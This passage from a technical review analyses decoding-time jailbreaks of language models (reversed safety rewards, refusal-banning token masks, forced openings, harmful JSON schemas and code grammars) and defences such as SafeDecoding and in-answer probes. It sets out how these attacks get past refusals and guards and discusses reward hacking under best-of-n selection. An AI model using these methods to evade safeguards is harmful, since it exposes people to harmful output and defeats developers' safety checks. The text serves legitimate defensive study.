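*Emulated disalignment*, the method of Zhou and colleagues, does without an unsafe model altogether. Its ingredients are a pretrained model and its aligned version, which developers often publish together. The attacker takes the safety reward given by their log-ratio, reverses its sign and applies it to the pretrained model:

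$$P_{\text{reversed}} \propto P_{\text{pretrained}}\left(\frac{P_{\text{aligned}}}{P_{\text{pretrained}}}\right)^{-\alpha} = \frac{P_{\text{pretrained}}^{\,\alpha+1}}{P_{\text{aligned}}^{\,\alpha}}$$

Zhou and colleagues claim that a safer aligned model produces a more harmful reversal. A two-token example with $\alpha = 1$ supports this claim. Suppose the pretrained model answers a harmful request half the time. The reversed system then answers 80% of the time if the aligned model answers 20% of the time, and 95% of the time if the aligned model answers only 5% of the time.

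A real vocabulary also contains nonsense, which aligned models avoid even more than harmful answers. The formula favors whatever the aligned model avoids, so it favors gibberish as well as harmful text. Suppose the pretrained model refuses with probability 0.49, answers with 0.50 and produces gibberish with 0.01, while the aligned model's probabilities are 0.9499, 0.05 and 0.0001. At $\alpha = 1$, the reversed system gives a harmful answer 80% of the time and gibberish 16%. At $\alpha = 2$, gibberish rises to 67% and harmful answers drop to 33%.

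To test the claim under controlled conditions, Zhou and colleagues aligned one model at seven strengths, using the same preference data each time, and reversed each aligned model with the formula. For comparison, they trained seven models directly towards harmful answers. A separate reward model scored the responses to harmful queries. Over most of the range, safer aligned models produced more harmful reversals, as claimed. Reversal also produced more harmful responses than direct harmful training, even though the training used far more computation.

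The pattern did not hold at the strongest alignment. The reversed models tended to write very short replies and fell well behind the directly trained ones, and a larger $\alpha$ widened the gap. This should not reassure developers much, because a smaller $\alpha$ still worked at this level of alignment. The experiment supports the claim for light and moderate alignment, although a reward model trained on the same preference data did the scoring.

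On published models, the attack had a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. Zhou and colleagues write that the method "doubles" the harmfulness of pretrained models. Averaged over all the test sets, only the Alpaca family's harmful rate doubled, from 27.4% to 57.6%, while Llama 2's rose by about three quarters, from 21.3% to 37.0%. Both the starting figure and the attack used a prompt that asked for malicious behaviour. Some of the increase had nothing to do with alignment, since contrasting the pretrained Llama 2 with itself under a harmless prompt already gave a harmful rate of 28.0%.

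The sample answers printed for emulated disalignment are mostly hateful rants, some in reply to innocent questions. Since the pretrained model would rarely refuse anyway, the attack mainly makes its output more hostile. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking poses a different danger because it can give an attacker access to the knowledge of a model much larger than the guide.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

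Both attacks need models that share a vocabulary, which usually means models from one family. Qian and colleagues propose Reward Stealing, which removes this requirement by learning the safety reward from an aligned model's answers alone.

The attacker collects the aligned model's responses to harmful prompts and trains two further models against each other. A scoring model learns to score those responses above the ones written by a generator, while the generator learns to write responses that score well. As the generator improves, the scoring model has to find subtler signs of safe behaviour, until its scores approximate the reward behind the original alignment. During an attack, the system subtracts this score from the log-probabilities of the model under attack, which makes safer continuations less likely. It barely adjusts tokens that have little effect on the score, which keeps the text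 readable. Training the generator alongside the scoring model, rather than keeping it fixed, raised the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5 14B from 25.7% to 48.5%.

The attacker can learn the reward from behaviour alone, but carrying out the attack requires seeing and changing the target model's token probabilities. The method transfers well, and Qian and colleagues used one reward learned from Llama 3.1 8B against models from three families. The generator also doesn't have to be a pretrained model. When they learned the reward from two aligned models, one stricter than the other, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 83.2%, close to the standard version's 85.2%.

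These success rates count every response that lacks a standard refusal phrase, including gibberish, evasive replies and general remarks about the topic. They can also miss answers that apologise and then help. We can gauge how much the rates overstate success from the average harmfulness ratings that Qian and colleagues publish next to them. A judge model rated responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 4 as the lowest rating for explicitly prohibited content. If a share $f$ of the responses rates at least 4, the average is at least $1 + 3f$, so an average of 1.24 means that at most 8% of responses were that harmful. The table gives this upper limit for the AdvBench results.

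| Model under attack | Weak-to-strong: no refusal phrase | Weak-to-strong: rated 4 or 5, at most | Reward Stealing: no refusal phrase | Reward Stealing: rated 4 or 5, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.1% | 47% | 85.2% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7% | 32% | 86.2% | 43% |
| Gemma 7B | 68.8% | 13% | 67.7% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.7% | 2% | 26.5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9% | 11% | 46.3% | 16% |
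| Qwen2.5 14B | 18.8% | 3% | 48.5% | 8% |

For the Qwen and Gemma models, most of the reported successes can't have been seriously harmful answers. Reward Stealing still has the higher ceiling in every row, and it produces far more fluent text. On Llama 3.1 8B, its successful answers had an average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) of 19, compared with 838 for weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

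Zhao and colleagues also counted refusal phrases, so their 99% needs the same check. It holds up better, because the attacked Llama 2 70B did comply. GPT-4 rated the model's AdvBench answers at 4.07 on average, which is possible only if more than half of the rated answers scored above 3.

### Could the attacker simply fine-tune the model?

Anyone who holds the weights of an open model can train its refusals away. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking needs the same weights and gets similar results, so it may seem to add nothing. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on harmful examples, the model answered 93.7% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 99.4% under weak-to-strong jailbreaking, and the harmfulness scores were close.

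They reply that guiding a large model takes fewer resources than fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes a lot of hardware, while fine-tuning one with 7 billion takes much less, and running two such guides adds only about 20% to the large model's computation. Reward Stealing takes even less preparation, since Qian and colleagues trained their scoring model in about 14 minutes on one graphics card and then reused it. Many attackers would not need to train anything, because people already publish small models with their refusals removed. Lu and colleagues used two of them as guides.

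But the attacker has to run the large model anyway, and the gap has narrowed with fine-tuning methods that use less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. Academic researchers used this approach to make the 70-billion-parameter model that refused maths. For an open model of ordinary size, the objection seems right: hostile guides add little to what an attacker could already do.

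The case is stronger for the largest open models, and for any release whose safety argument rests on making the weights hard to retrain. That safeguard would not stop a guide, which steers the model without retraining it. The same guide can work against every larger model with the same vocabulary, so someone assessing a large open model should look at its small relatives, including unsafe versions that other people have published. They should also look at models with other vocabularies, because the byte-level conversion of Hayase and colleagues allows those to be used as guides too.

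### Training against harmful answers and hiding probabilities

Zhao and colleagues tried a defence similar to unlearning, training Llama 2 13B for 100 steps to make 200 known harmful answers less likely. The model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems barely changed. The success rate of weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which uses a hostile guide, fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points from around 99%, although they report a 20% reduction in the paper's introduction. The success rates of attacks that only change sampling settings fell by 20 to 40 points.

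The gain was probably so small because such training changes only the large model's term in the formula. In the two-token example, the large model would have to comply less than 0.07% of the time to keep the combined system's compliance at 5%. An attacker who then raised $\alpha$ to 1.5 would bring compliance back up to 32%. Zhao and colleagues didn't report a test against an attacker who adapts by raising $\alpha$, so the small improvement may be temporary.

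Developers who host their models can also give the guide less information. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) notes that attacks on logits may weaken when an interface hides the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the top five probabilities would be enough for an attacker. Qian and colleagues have since shown that partial lists can be enough for Reward Stealing. Using only the top log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned, they reached 75.2% on AdvBench against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.7% against GPT-4o, both now old. By the ceiling used in the table, at most 7% of the GPT-4o answers contained explicitly prohibited content.

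They also tested a rule that lets the system choose only among its few most probable tokens. Reward Stealing kept working until the list was so short that ordinary text became less varied. This fits the overlap that Zhao and colleagues measured, since a short list will often still include a token that leads to a harmful answer. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text did little against Reward Stealing at moderate thresholds, though it should catch much of the garbled output of weak-to-strong jailbreaking on Llama 3.1 8B.

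Returning no probabilities at all would block the direct attack, but it would also remove a feature that honest developers use. Zhao and colleagues did not test their attack on a closed model, but they point out that attackers may still be able to reconstruct hidden logits with extraction techniques.

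## When the attacker sets rules on which tokens are allowed

An attacker can overrule a refusal without a second model, using only a fixed rule about which tokens may appear. The rule doesn't depend on what the text means. Hiding the model's probabilities doesn't help when the service itself applies the caller's rule.

### What remains after a ban on refusals

Written with probabilities instead of logits, the masking rule divides each allowed token's probability $P(y)$ by the total for the allowed set $A$:

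$$P_A(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{v \in A} P(v)} \ \text{ if } y \in A, \qquad P_A(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request can open with a refusal (probability 0.98), a harmful answer (0.015) or a harmless change of subject (0.005). If a rule forbids the refusal, the other two probabilities are divided by their sum, 0.02, so the harmful answer rises to 0.015/0.02 = 0.75 and the change of subject to 0.25. The harmful answer is still three times as likely as the change of subject, as it was before the ban.

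More of the usual refusal training may not help. If it raised the refusal's probability to 0.998 and shrank the other two openings in proportion, to 0.0015 and 0.0005, their probabilities after the ban would again be 0.75 and 0.25. If training instead left the refusal at 0.98 but changed the other two to 0.001 and 0.019, the harmful answer would get only 5% after the ban. The attack's success depends on the relative probabilities of openings the model almost never produces, which an ordinary refusal test hardly measures.

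A token bias is a softer version of the same rule. In this example, subtracting 5 from the refusal's logit reduces the refusal rate to 25%, and subtracting 10 reduces it to 0.2%. Real refusals can start in many ways, though, so banning a list of words blocks only the refusals that start with those words.

### Forced openings and continuous pressure

Rules can also force tokens to appear. An attacker can write the start of the reply by using a very large bias, a mask that allows only one token, or a prefilled answer. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked two signals inside open models during such an opening, one linked to words of refusal and one to words about harm. Both weakened, but only the refusal signal fell to the level seen with harmless requests. The harm signal stayed detectable while the model wrote the rest of the reply.

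*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) likewise found that a model under this attack represents the request as harmful just as strongly as it does the requests it refuses. The information a defence needs is therefore still inside the model. The paper also found that a model without safety training depended on the forced opening in the same way, which suggests that the attack relies on the ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently.

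Once the forced words end, the model chooses every later token itself and may still refuse. If it has a 10% chance of refusing at each of the next ten sentences, it completes the harmful answer about 35% of the time. A hostile guide that stays active and cuts that chance to 1% per sentence raises the completion rate to about 90%.

Zhao and colleagues support this point with an earlier result, in which forcing an agreeable first word succeeded only 33% of the time on Llama 2, compared with about 99% for their continuous guidance. Continuous guidance probably works better than a forced opening, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The 33% appears to come from *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023), which tested a fine-tuned variant of Llama 2 7B and also replaced refusal words throughout the answer. A separate language model classified 33.3% of the responses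 as harmful. The same attack succeeded 79.4% of the time when success meant the absence of refusal words, which is closer to how Zhao and colleagues counted. A slightly longer opening, with no word replacement, reached 64.2% on the stricter harmfulness measure.

Attackers can also try many openings for the model's response. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open models. Across six recent large models, openings that expressed generic agreement worked on an average of 19.6% of requests. When the attacker could use every kind, the success rate approached 100% for nearly all six models and was 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

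These totals count a request as answered if any of 115 tries succeeds, so some of the effect comes from repetition. Even with no forced opening, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 tries each. The totals also include cases where a reasoning model wrote harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. Whether those cases count as failures for a product depends on whether users can read the reasoning.

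A fixed rule can also steer the whole answer by banning refusal words throughout. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, combined such a ban with a forced opening. Llama 2 7B answered none of the AdvBench requests without the attack, which succeeded on 92.6% of them. A language model judged the answers, so this figure reflects more than the absence of refusal words. At least for that older model, two simple rules did nearly as well as a specially trained guide.

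### The schema as a second channel

*ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accept a schema as a setting separate from the prompt. A guard that reads only the prompt never receives the schema. Schemas can fix text as well as structure. Where a schema allows exactly one value, the mask forces every token of that value into the answer, and the model continues from it as it would from text it had chosen itself. An attacker can therefore put the harmful request in the schema and keep the prompt entirely harmless.

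In a 2025 study, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on 13 models and five sets of harmful requests. The simpler version of the attack put the harmful request openly in the schema and succeeded 95.8% of the time on average. A second version split the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither looked harmful alone. It succeeded 94.3% to 99.5% of the time on four 2025 models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b). It did somewhat worse against GPT-4o mini, apparently because that smaller, less capable model sometimes failed to put the request back together.

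In a case study of one model, Phi-3.5-MoE, requiring JSON output was enough to cut the probability of refusal by about half. A developer with no bad intentions can therefore lower a model's refusal rate by asking for structured output.

### Harmless grammars that block refusals

A schema can enable an attack without containing harmful content. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) restricted models to the ordinary grammar of a programming language and sent them requests for malicious code. The grammar rules out a normal refusal in English, so the model has to write some program.

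On five models the researchers ran themselves, average success rose from 54.9% to 81.8%. On five hosted models, including GPT-5, it rose from 22.0% to 67.4%. A stricter measure counts only code that carries out the malicious function in the request. By that measure, success against the hosted models rose from 11.0% to 36.6%, so only a little over half of the attacks that succeeded by the broad measure produced code that did what the attacker wanted. A judge model scored the code on both measures. It agreed with human raters on 87 of 100 sampled responses for the broad measure and 85 for the strict one.

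GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini resisted the attack better than the other hosted models, partly because they often filled the program with a stock statement that does nothing. When the researchers excluded that statement from the grammar, GPT-5's failure rate on one test set rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. An attacker who knows about a fixed harmless filler can ban it, just as they can ban a refusal.

### Training safe answers that are not refusals

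In the opening example, a ban on refusals did little damage once the model preferred the harmless opening to the harmful one. Strategic Deflection trains models to have that preference. Rachidy and colleagues built 3,400 pairs of answers to harmful requests. Both answers in a pair start with the same agreeable phrase, but the preferred one then discusses something related and harmless, while the rejected one complies. A model trained on these pairs learns to follow an agreeable opening with a safe answer.

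The training cut the success rate of the combined attack, which forces an opening and bans refusal words, from 92.6% to 34.9% on Llama 2 7B, from 89.3% to 8.5% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 94.7% to 13.1% on Mistral 7B. Training Llama 3.2 3B took about 3 hours and 17 minutes on one graphics card. Scores on short tests of general ability mostly changed by three points or less. Without an attack, the models still refused most harmful requests, although Llama 3.2's rate of explicit refusals dropped from 95.8% to 85.6%.

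The choice of training method mattered a great deal. The researchers used contrastive preference optimization, which widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers and also directly raises the probability of the preferred ones. Direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, widens the gap relative to a reference model. Llama 3.2 trained this way on the same data failed 72.6% of the time. The tests also used a fixed attack, whose opening resembled the agreeable phrases used in training. An attacker who knows the defence might find openings from which the model has not learned to deflect.

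Zhang, Lu and Li apply a similar idea to code. They train the model to prefer a refusal in English to harmless code, and harmless code to malicious code. The model then refuses when it can use English and writes harmless code when a grammar rules out English. The harmless code varies because it is drawn at random from an ordinary collection of snippets, so an attacker has no single pattern to ban. The training used 2,000 malicious requests with five snippets each, plus 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's coding skill.

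The table shows attack success under the code grammar, averaged over two test sets, and the share of ordinary coding tasks the models solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Attack success, no added training | Trained only to refuse | Trained with harmless code | Coding tasks solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 68.6% → 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 49.3% → 51.5% |
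| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.7% → 46.9% |

Ordinary safety tests reveal little about how a model behaves under a grammar. After refusal-only training, Qwen2.5-Coder answered only 5.4% of the malicious requests when it could write freely, but 77.4% under the grammar. Llama 3's coding skill fell by nearly seven points under the new defence, a substantial drop for a model that people use to write code.

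The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, in which another model revised the grammar for up to ten rounds to exclude the harmless code it had seen. Success ranged from 4.4% to 12.6%. They scored only the response from the last round, but a real attacker could keep the best response from any round. If the rounds were independent and each succeeded 6% of the time, at least one in ten rounds would succeed 46% of the time. Rounds on the same request are surely not independent, so the true figure should be below 46%, but the published rates probably understate how often a real attacker would succeed.

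With either kind of training, a developer whose legitimate request looks malicious may receive unrelated code or an answer to a different question, with no sign that the model declined. A program that reads the output automatically could then use it.

### Repeating the safety check during the answer

Other defences are meant to restore the refusal after a harmful start. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This "deep alignment" helps against forced openings, but a ban on refusal words can suppress a later refusal as easily as an early one. In the test by Rachidy and colleagues, deep alignment reduced the combined attack's success on Llama 2 to 59.4%, while deflection reduced it to 34.9%. Results also vary by model. The training method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language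 Models* (2026) cut the average success of attacks with forced openings of 5 to 25 tokens from 49.6% to 21.7%, but they still succeeded against Llama 3 8B more than 83% of the time.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) checks for harmful answers as the model writes them, without changing the model's weights. Chat models receive special marker tokens just before each answer, and safety training has repeatedly paired those markers with the decision to refuse. Inserting the markers again mid-answer makes the model reassess what it has written. At regular intervals, the system copies the text so far into a side branch and adds the markers there. One version, called Rethinking, lets the model write up to 20 more tokens in the branch and stops the real answer if a refusal appears. The other, called Linear Probe, uses a simple classifier to decide whether the answer is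 harmful from the model's internal state at the inserted markers, without generating text in the branch.

The main test made the model begin its response with the opening of a long harmful answer. After 500 forced tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets. Deep alignment raised the refusal rate to between 47% and 61%, Rethinking to between 79% and 94%, and Linear Probe to at least 99.7%. An external guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, did almost as well as the probe, with 95.6% to 99.6%.

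The probe's main advantage over such a guard is that it uses less time and memory. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes however long the answer is, because the probe reuses computation the model has already done. An external guard of similar size needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to read a 10,000-token answer. On eight sets of harmless questions, the probe wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers. It also remained effective after later fine-tuning. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training cut deep alignment's refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%, while the probe stayed above 99% after 1,000 steps.

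These experiments do not cover bans on refusal words. Rethinking's side branch has to run without the caller's token rules, because such a ban would stop it from producing the refusal that Rethinking checks for. Linear Probe doesn't have this problem, but its classifier was trained on ordinary conversations and needs separate tests on JSON and code. Some harmful text can also reach the user before a check stops the answer.

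*J-Anchor* acts sooner. It measures the refusal signal before the forced opening and raises it again whenever it falls. Yang and colleagues report large reductions in attack success without retraining. Like Linear Probe, their method needs the model's internal states, so it suits an operator who runs the model and keeps attackers away from the software. Someone running an open model can remove either defense.

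### Inspecting schemas and keeping refusals possible

A provider that receives schemas can also inspect them before use. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added a guard that inspected the schema, the success rate of an attack with an openly harmful schema fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. Inspection is much weaker when the harmful content is split between the prompt and the schema. A check that used GPT-4o to read both together caught only 24.2% of attempts, so the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. When the two parts arrived in separate requests, detection dropped to 5.3%, because the check read one request at a time. Inspecting the schema also doesn't help when it is a standard programming grammar, because the grammar contains nothing harmful.

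These figures are for checks on the input. A guard that checks the finished answer receives the whole harmful text, wherever the request came from. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues object that such guards add delay and cost, and that they confuse harmful answers with legitimate safety research in the same form. That confusion is a reason to expect errors from output guards, but the 75.8% doesn't measure how often they fail.

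Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts the internal states leading to harmful text, also helps, up to a point. The researchers tested it on Llama 3 8B with 50 requests. The success rate of the openly harmful schema fell from 84% to 32%, and the model still filled in ordinary schemas about as reliably as before. Adding a jailbreak prompt to the schema raised the success rate back to 78%. The prompt alone succeeded only 6% of the time, so testing the two attacks separately would have missed most of that risk.

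Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, reserving a refusal token that no caller's grammar can mask. In the opening example, the model could then refuse 98% of the time under any schema, provided it had been trained to refuse using that token. Software that relies on structured output would have to handle replies that are refusals instead of valid records, but it could at least detect that the model had refused.

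## When a prompt is aimed at a protective guide

An attacker who can only write prompts may face a protective guide, which the operator has attached to make refusals more likely.

A protective guide can fail in three ways. The prompt may cause it to steer towards a harmful answer. The guide may steer towards a refusal, but too weakly to change the steered model's answer. Or the system may follow the guide so closely that the guide's mistakes determine the output. Operators can't fix all three by adjusting the guide's strength, because a stronger guide does more damage when it is wrong.

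### A refusal expert for the first two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first word of a chat model's response, words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among the top candidates. Their defence uses a second model, the expert, to make those words more likely.

The expert is a copy of the steered model, fine-tuned on the model's own refusals. To collect them, the model is given 36 harmful requests twice each, and GPT-4 filters out everything but the clear refusals, leaving at most 72. Fine-tuning takes less than a minute. Refusals from a public dataset aren't used because they would change the expert's first tokens too much, leaving the two models with few sensible candidate tokens in common.

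During generation, both models rank the possible next tokens. The system takes the top $k$ tokens from each ranking and increases $k$ until the two lists share at least five. Only the shared tokens remain candidates. If $p$ is the steered model's probability for a token and $p'$ is the expert's, the token's score is

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\left(p'(x) - p(x)\right)$$

The system does this for the first two tokens only, then lets the steered model write the rest alone. This keeps the slowdown to between 3% and 7%.

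Suppose a jailbreak has cut the steered model's chance of refusing to 0.3, but the expert still refuses with probability 0.95. With an illustrative weight of $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined system refuses with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.3) = 0.625. If the same prompt also lowers the expert's chance of refusing to 0.3, the difference is zero and the guide adds nothing, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

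Xu and colleagues used a weight of 3 and always picked the top-scoring token. With a weight this large, the guide can cause a refusal even when it would probably answer on its own. Suppose the steered model refuses with probability 0.05 and the expert with probability 0.3. Refusing scores 0.05 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.8 and answering scores 0.2, so the system refuses. This may be why SafeDecoding did better than its expert alone. Prompts from PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 18% of the time against the expert and 4% against the combination.

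A weight above 1 also has a drawback, because the formula then subtracts a multiple of the steered model's probability. Suppose the weight is 3, and the steered model refuses with probability 0.6 and the expert with 0.55. Either model alone is more likely to refuse than answer, but the refusal scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.45 and the answer scores 0.55, so the combined system answers. An attacker who knew the weight could look for prompts that weaken the expert slightly more than the steered model. A weight between 0 and 1 prevents this attack because the result always lies between the two models' probabilities, but it also makes the guide weaker against ordinary jailbreaks.

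### How well the refusal expert held up

On Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model with weak safety training, SafeDecoding cut the success rates of six attacks from 40–100% to 0–9%. The model's score on a standard test of helpfulness fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10, while the expert alone scored 3.46 because it also refused harmless requests. Dolphin, a model its developer deliberately left uncensored, was much harder to protect. With the defence, it still answered 66% of plain harmful requests, down from 90%, and a ready-made attack called DeepInception succeeded every time with or without the defence.

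These rates count any response with a standard refusal phrase as a refusal, which makes a defence that controls only the first two tokens look more effective than it is. Xu and colleagues mention that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused and then complied. Their results for another model, Guanaco, show this effect. DeepInception's success rate there was only 2%, but GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses at 2.54 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the other 98% had all been rated harmless, the average could not have exceeded 1.08.

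*SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) independently tested SafeDecoding alongside the paper's own defence and found more gaps. GPT-4o mini judged whether answers were harmful. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of TAP, another attack that uses a language model to write its prompts, from 84% to 12%. It cut the success rate of requests translated into other languages from 30% to 12%. Each figure is based on 50 requests. The translated prompts probably get past the expert because its few training examples don't resemble them.

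These results don't cover an attacker who knows about the guide. Xu and colleagues generated prompts for each model with existing attack methods, and they report no attack aimed at the combined distribution. PAIR's 18% success against the expert is therefore a lower bound on what a targeted attack could achieve, since nobody aimed those prompts at the expert. Fine-tuning also leaves the expert closely related to the steered model, so one prompt is more likely to work on both. Xu and colleagues expect new attacks and suggest choosing the weight and the number of protected tokens at random. That would make the combination harder to predict, but it would not help against a prompt that works on both models.

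### Using disagreement as an alarm

SafeDecoding needs an expert as large as the steered model. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) replaced that expert with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model they had trained to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. Simply substituting TinyLlama into SafeDecoding's formula did not work, because a large weight made the steered model worse at mathematics and a small weight gave too little protection.

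The solution is to vary the guidance with the amount of disagreement. The small expert also drafts tokens for the large model, as in speculative decoding. After every seven tokens, the system calculates the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the expert proposed and the combined distribution accepted. The ratio is high on a harmless request, where both models favor a helpful answer, and falls on a jailbreak, where the large model complies while the expert drafts a refusal.

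The ratio selects between two sets of candidate tokens:

- While the ratio is high, the system uses the *intersection*, the tokens near the top of both models' lists. If the large model's favourites are missing from it, the system uses the large model's own list instead. The expert's weight is low (0.3 for the Llama 2 models).
- When the ratio falls below a threshold, the system switches to the *union*, the top ten tokens from each model, and raises the expert's weight to 0.8.

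The union matters because a jailbreak can push every refusal token far down the large model's list. The intersection may then contain no refusal tokens, and no weight can restore one. With the union, a refusal token can be included even if only the expert ranks it highly.

The main test forced each model to begin with the first words of a harmful answer, which requires more access than writing a prompt. With 20 forced tokens, the new method cut attack success on Llama 2 13B from 32.4% to 5.5%. SafeDecoding left it at 30.6%, presumably because its expert had learned to refuse only at the start. The new method also took 29% less time per token than the undefended model, but it lowered arithmetic accuracy from 32.3% to 26.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut attack success from 49.8% to 5.9% and accuracy from 81.8% to 75.2%, whereas retraining the large model directly left it with only 10.3% accuracy.

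A prompt that makes both models comply defeats the guide and the alarm together, because both depend on the same small expert model. The expert drafts a harmful answer, the large model accepts it, and the match ratio stays high. If the large model refuses with probability 0.05 and the expert with 0.9, the alarm goes off and the combined probability of refusal is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.73. If the prompt lowers the expert's probability to 0.1, the alarm does not go off and the combined probability is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.065.

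Wang and colleagues tested existing attack methods, but no prompt built to make both models comply. Their results on Vicuna suggest that such prompts deserve a test. PAIR still succeeded against Vicuna 18% of the time, compared with 4% under SafeDecoding. GCG, which searches for adversarial text using the model's gradients, succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 0%. The researchers attribute the gap to the different conversational styles of TinyLlama and Vicuna. Another possible reason is that an expert as small as TinyLlama is easier to fool with a disguised request.

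Two details of the alarm also make it easier to evade. Raising the expert's weight in the intersection from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the success rate of forced openings from 5.5% to 8.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a heavier weight makes the combined distribution resemble the expert's, which raises the match ratio and makes the alarm less likely to go off. The alarm's threshold also starts at 0.6 and drops by 0.1 after every window without a switch, because the two models agree more as the text gets longer. It reaches zero after six such windows, or 42 tokens, after which almost no disagreement can set off the alarm. An answer that became harmful only after a long harmless opening might go unnoticed, but the paper reports no test of such answers.

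### Steering by a reward model

Other protective guides score text instead of proposing it. ARGS, short for alignment as reward-guided search, takes the ten or so most probable next tokens at each position and adds each one in turn to the text so far. A reward model scores each result as if it were a finished answer. The system then picks the token with the highest value of

$$\log p(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x)$$

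where $1/\beta$ is the steering strength. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.61 and a reward of 1, and another has a probability of 0.05 and a reward of 3. At strength 0.5 the totals are about 0 and −1.5, so the likely token wins. At strength 2 they are about 1.5 and 3, so the unlikely one wins. If its reward of 3 was a mistake, strong steering has just selected the mistake.

Weak steering can fail to overcome the steered model's preference even when the reward model correctly identifies the better answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, imagine a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, with a user who values them at 1 and 2 respectively. Steering at strength 1 raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, but the same exaggeration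 would be harmful wherever the reward model ranked the answers wrongly.

Reward models disagree enough to make such errors a practical concern. When Wang and colleagues had two public reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts, the two agreed on the best answer only 19.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. Some of this disagreement reflects different training preferences rather than mistakes. But an operator who follows either model very closely relies on judgments that another reasonable reward model would often reject.

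They also tested ARGS at increasing steering strengths, using it to steer Qwen3-8B on 1,000 ordinary test prompts. GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with those of the unsteered model. At strength 0.5 there was no sign of trouble. At higher strengths, up to 2, the reward model's scores kept rising while the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward improves while the real quality declines. An operator who tracks only the reward will miss it, unlike plain over-steering, where the reward falls as the text degenerates.

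### Why choosing among more answers can backfire

The same thing happens in best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ complete answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose that, for some prompt, 1% of the steered model's answers are harmful, but the reward model wrongly scores them above all the others. A single random answer is then harmful 1% of the time, the best of ten 9.6% of the time, and the best of a hundred 63% of the time. An attacker only needs to find such a prompt and can leave the reward model unchanged.

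Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this mathematically. They replace each answer's score by its rank $u$ among the model's possible answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer has a uniformly distributed rank, and the best of $n$ has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. If $r(u)$ is the true quality of answers at rank $u$, the expected true quality is

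$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

If true quality equals the rank for the lower 99% of answers and zero for the misjudged top 1%, then $f$ is 0.49 for one answer, 0.81 for ten and 0.36 for a hundred.

They prove that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise. The theorem covers best-of-$n$ and a variant that draws a random number of answers.

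Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer has a true value of 1 if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or in the top 0.1%, and a value of 0 otherwise. Then

$$f(n) = 0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$$

This gives 0.40 for one answer, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for fifty and 0.63 for a thousand, so quality rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-$n$, the conclusion does hold when $r$ itself changes direction at most once. Integrating by parts shows why:

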